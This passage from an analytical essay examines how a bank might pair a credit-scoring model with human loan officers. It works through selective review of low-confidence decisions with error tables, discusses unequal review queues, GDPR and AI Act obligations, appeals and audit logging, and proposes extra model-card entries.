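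Choosing good reviewers is harder, because nobody has a reliable method for identifying them in advance. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most people's overrides are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage, while a few people do better than the model. They describe these people as lenders, but the study they cite, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, was about judges deciding on bail. The bank would have to test its officers on files whose outcomes it knows, and repeat the tests after they start the job.

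Applicants may value a competent person too. Yurrita and colleagues asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants considered a person working with an AI more able and more benevolent than an AI alone. Those who thought the decision-maker was able and honest tended to find the process fairer. But two earlier studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness when a person supervised every automated decision, or only those with low confidence, so the bank shouldn't assume that review will make applicants feel fairly treated.

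### Which cases the officer sees

With the officer's rates of 40% and 3%, reviewing all 10,000 decisions adds more errors than it removes. Selective review gives the same officer cases in which the model is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the 1,000 least confident decisions contain 250 of the 500 errors:

| What the officer reviews | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
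| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 decisions | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 1,000 decisions chosen at random | 20 | 29 | 509 |
| The 1,000 least confident decisions | 100 | 23 | 423 |

Selective review leaves about 420 errors, the lowest figure in the table, and takes a tenth of the work of full review. A quarter of the decisions the officer reviews are wrong, well above this officer's break-even rate of about 7%. Fewer than 3% of the other 9,000 are wrong, and reviewing them would correct 100 errors but add more than 260.

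These results depend on what "least confident" means. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, which is highest when a model gives an applicant a 50% chance of defaulting. That suits a lender with a 50% cutoff, but this bank refuses anyone above 10%. Its closest decisions are therefore about people near 10%, such as the applicant at 12%, while an applicant at 50% is a clear refusal. The bank should also send the officer anyone who has little in common with past borrowers, because the model's estimate for them may be badly wrong.

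The officer also needs to review a random sample of the confident decisions, as some agent teams did. A 5% sample of the 9,000 confident decisions would contain about 12 errors. At the usual rates, the officer would fix five of them but also overturn about 13 correct decisions, so most of the changes would be mistakes. The bank should use this sample to measure errors, and have a second officer review the file before anyone changes a decision.

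If selective review means that no person looks at the other 9,000 decisions, Article 22 applies to the refusals among them, and the bank needs one of the article's three exceptions. The bank might avoid this problem by having an officer sign off on every decision, but it might also make more mistakes. It could instead automate only the approvals and have an officer read every refusal. With the officer in this example, that would improve accuracy only if more than about 7% of the refusals were wrong.

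### Difficult cases and unequal queues

Decisions that are hard for a model may also be hard for people, as they were in the face-recognition experiment. The pile of 1,000 loans has three right decisions for every wrong one, so to reduce errors, the officer must be more than three times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If the officer corrected 20% of the errors in the pile and overturned 10% of the right decisions, the bank would have 525 errors, 25 more than with no review.

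A further objection is that the model may be uncertain about some groups more often than others. Sargeant and colleagues point out that predictions tend to be less certain for groups with thin or incomplete credit histories. Their applications then go to manual review more often, take longer and depend more on which officer reads them. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants are recent immigrants, and 400 of them are sent to manual review, compared with 600 of the other 8,000. Then 20% of the immigrants would have to wait for an officer, compared with 7.5% of the other applicants.

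Whether this harms the group depends on what the officer does. If a quarter of the decisions about those 400 people are wrong, the officer's usual rates would correct 40 errors and add nine. Immigrants would wait longer, but more of the errors in their cases would be corrected. But if the officer distrusts foreign documents and overturns 15% of the correct decisions, review would add 45 errors and leave the group worse off. Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned about cases where the model would cautiously approve an applicant but the officer refuses.

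Under British equality law, a lender could arguably be liable for indirect discrimination if a neutral review rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender would then have to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, which would be difficult if a less harmful alternative were available. For example, the lender could recalibrate the model so that about 10% of the immigrants it scores at a 10% risk of default do default. It could also set a different review threshold for each group, though treating applicants differently by group may raise other legal questions.

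The bank could also change what the officer sees. Some systems withhold uncertain predictions, so the officer decides without them. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the prediction with a warning, partly because even an uncertain estimate contains information. They accept that an officer may misread the warning as a reason to refuse, and they don't claim this approach improves decisions. The bank would have to compare approvals, overrides and waiting times across groups.

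### Evidence, time and records

The officer should see more than the score. Like the software that cited passages in debt cases, the loan screen could link the income figure to the payslip and each missed payment to the account record. It should also show anything the applicant has said about their income or missed payments. A general explanation of how the model works would probably help less, judging by the videos in the 2020 experiment.

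For the 1,000 uncertain cases, the bank could ask the officer to record a provisional decision before seeing the score and the warning. This would take too long for all 10,000 files but is more practical for a tenth of them. No experiment described here has tested this combination with loan officers.

An officer with eighty files in a four-hour afternoon has three minutes for each. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 files takes 500 hours. If the bank spends the same 500 hours on only the 1,000 selected files, the officer has half an hour for each, enough to call an employer or ask the applicant about a gap in the record. The bank will be tempted to cut staff instead. It's uncertain how much the extra time would help, but officers need time to find information the model lacks.

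Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging the model's uncertainty, whether it triggered a review, and whether and why the officer agreed. Officers should have to give a reason whether they agree or disagree. If only disagreeing required a reason, the extra work would encourage them to agree, as in the experiment with emissions figures. However, officers might paste the same sentence into every file, and researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions. The log should also include how long the file was open, although this doesn't prove that anyone read it.

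### Appeals

Appeals matter most to applicants whose refusals no person has seen. The refusal letter should tell them that a model scored the application, what information it used and how to reach an officer. Applicants interviewed by Vereschak and colleagues wanted this kind of information and influence. An applicant who knows the bank recorded a missed payment can explain that it entered the wrong account number.

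Appeals should go to an officer who didn't approve the refusal and who has the power to grant the loan. Software may help with the paperwork. According to the European Commission, a system that only manages complaints about loan decisions is not high-risk under the AI Act, provided it doesn't assess the applicant's creditworthiness. But if the bank relies on a contract or consent to automate refusals, software can't replace the human intervention that Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees.

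An applicant buying a house may lose it before the bank decides an appeal, so the bank could hold the loan terms open for two weeks and answer urgent appeals within days. This would make a refusal easier to reverse, much as a checkpoint does for a coding agent's changes, but it wouldn't help applicants who never appeal.

### When to give the model more or less autonomy

Only one student, who proposed a two-year admissions trial, suggested a condition for removing the human evaluators. The bank should set its own condition for removing human review before the system launches and people get used to the savings. For each range of model confidence, the bank needs three figures: the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, the share of those the officer corrects, and the share of right decisions the officer overturns. If review adds more errors than it removes in a range, the bank has a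 reason to let the model decide those cases, as long as appeals remain available. The bank should send more of the high-confidence cases to the officer if their error rate rises above the break-even rate.

The bank can estimate how often the officer corrects wrong decisions and how often the officer overturns right ones by mixing old loans with known outcomes into the pile. If the officer rejects 40 of 100 loans that later defaulted, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The bank needs a much larger sample to estimate the share of right decisions overturned, because that share is small and applies to far more cases. If the officer rejects 3 of 100 loans that were repaid, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. If the officer rejects 30 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 2% to 4%. Even an excellent officer would miss many of the bad loans, because some borrowers default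 after falling ill once the loan has been granted.

This test covers only loans that the bank granted. Without outcomes for refused applicants, the bank can't directly count wrongful refusals or tell whether the officer was right to uphold a refusal. The bank can plant mistakes in refused applicants' files, such as a misplaced digit on a payslip, to see whether the officer notices them, but this tests only the kinds of mistake the bank has thought of.

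To learn more, the bank could approve a small random group of the applicants it would normally refuse. At a default risk of 12%, each loan would lose an average of 200 euros (0.88 × 1,000 − 0.12 × 9,000), so 100 such loans would cost about 20,000 euros. The bank can probably afford that, but about 12 borrowers would default and might be left with debts and a worse credit record. It should therefore limit the experiment to applicants just above the cut-off and tell them about the risk. The results would take years, and the model may have changed by then.

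The bank should be quicker to restore human review than to remove it, because evidence for more autonomy takes longer to gather. A sudden rise in successful appeals or a gap between groups could justify more review within days, but the bank should wait for enough completed loans before letting the model decide more cases. Someone whose budget doesn't depend on the number of loan officers should judge whether the evidence justifies a change.

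### What developers should write down

The officer also needs to know what the developer knew, including doubts of the kind that students voiced but left out of their Model Cards. A card for the loan model could include four extra entries:

| Entry | What a loan developer might write |
|---|---|
| Rejected and doubtful options | I removed age because I thought using it was unfair. I kept the address, which may stand in for income. |
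| People affected | A wrongly refused applicant may lose a home. Seasonal workers and recent immigrants are most likely to be misjudged. |
| My own choices | I set the cut-off at 10% because I assumed that a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns. I did not count the cost to applicants. |
| Human review | A loan officer reads the 1,000 least confident decisions, has half an hour for each and can reverse any of them. |

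Part of this will become a legal duty. Annex IV of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires providers to document the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used. Providers must also record what the system optimises for, how accurate it is for particular groups and an assessment of the oversight it needs. The list does not explicitly mention options that developers rejected. A loan officer may never see the technical file, so the bank should put the relevant entries on the review screen.

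The first-person wording comes from the Extended Metacommunication Template, but nobody measured whether that form led to better designs. For the entry on affected people, developers could first imagine applying for the loan themselves, as den Braven and colleagues asked health-care developers to imagine being patients. The loan system's developers should then check their ideas with real applicants.

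None of these studies tested the four entries. Developers may leave out embarrassing choices if they expect a lawyer to read the card, and a longer form may just lead them to write more boilerplate. A bank could test the longer card by randomly assigning development teams to use either it or the usual one, then asking officers to review similar files with each. The longer card would be worth keeping if it helped officers fix more errors without overturning more correct decisions.
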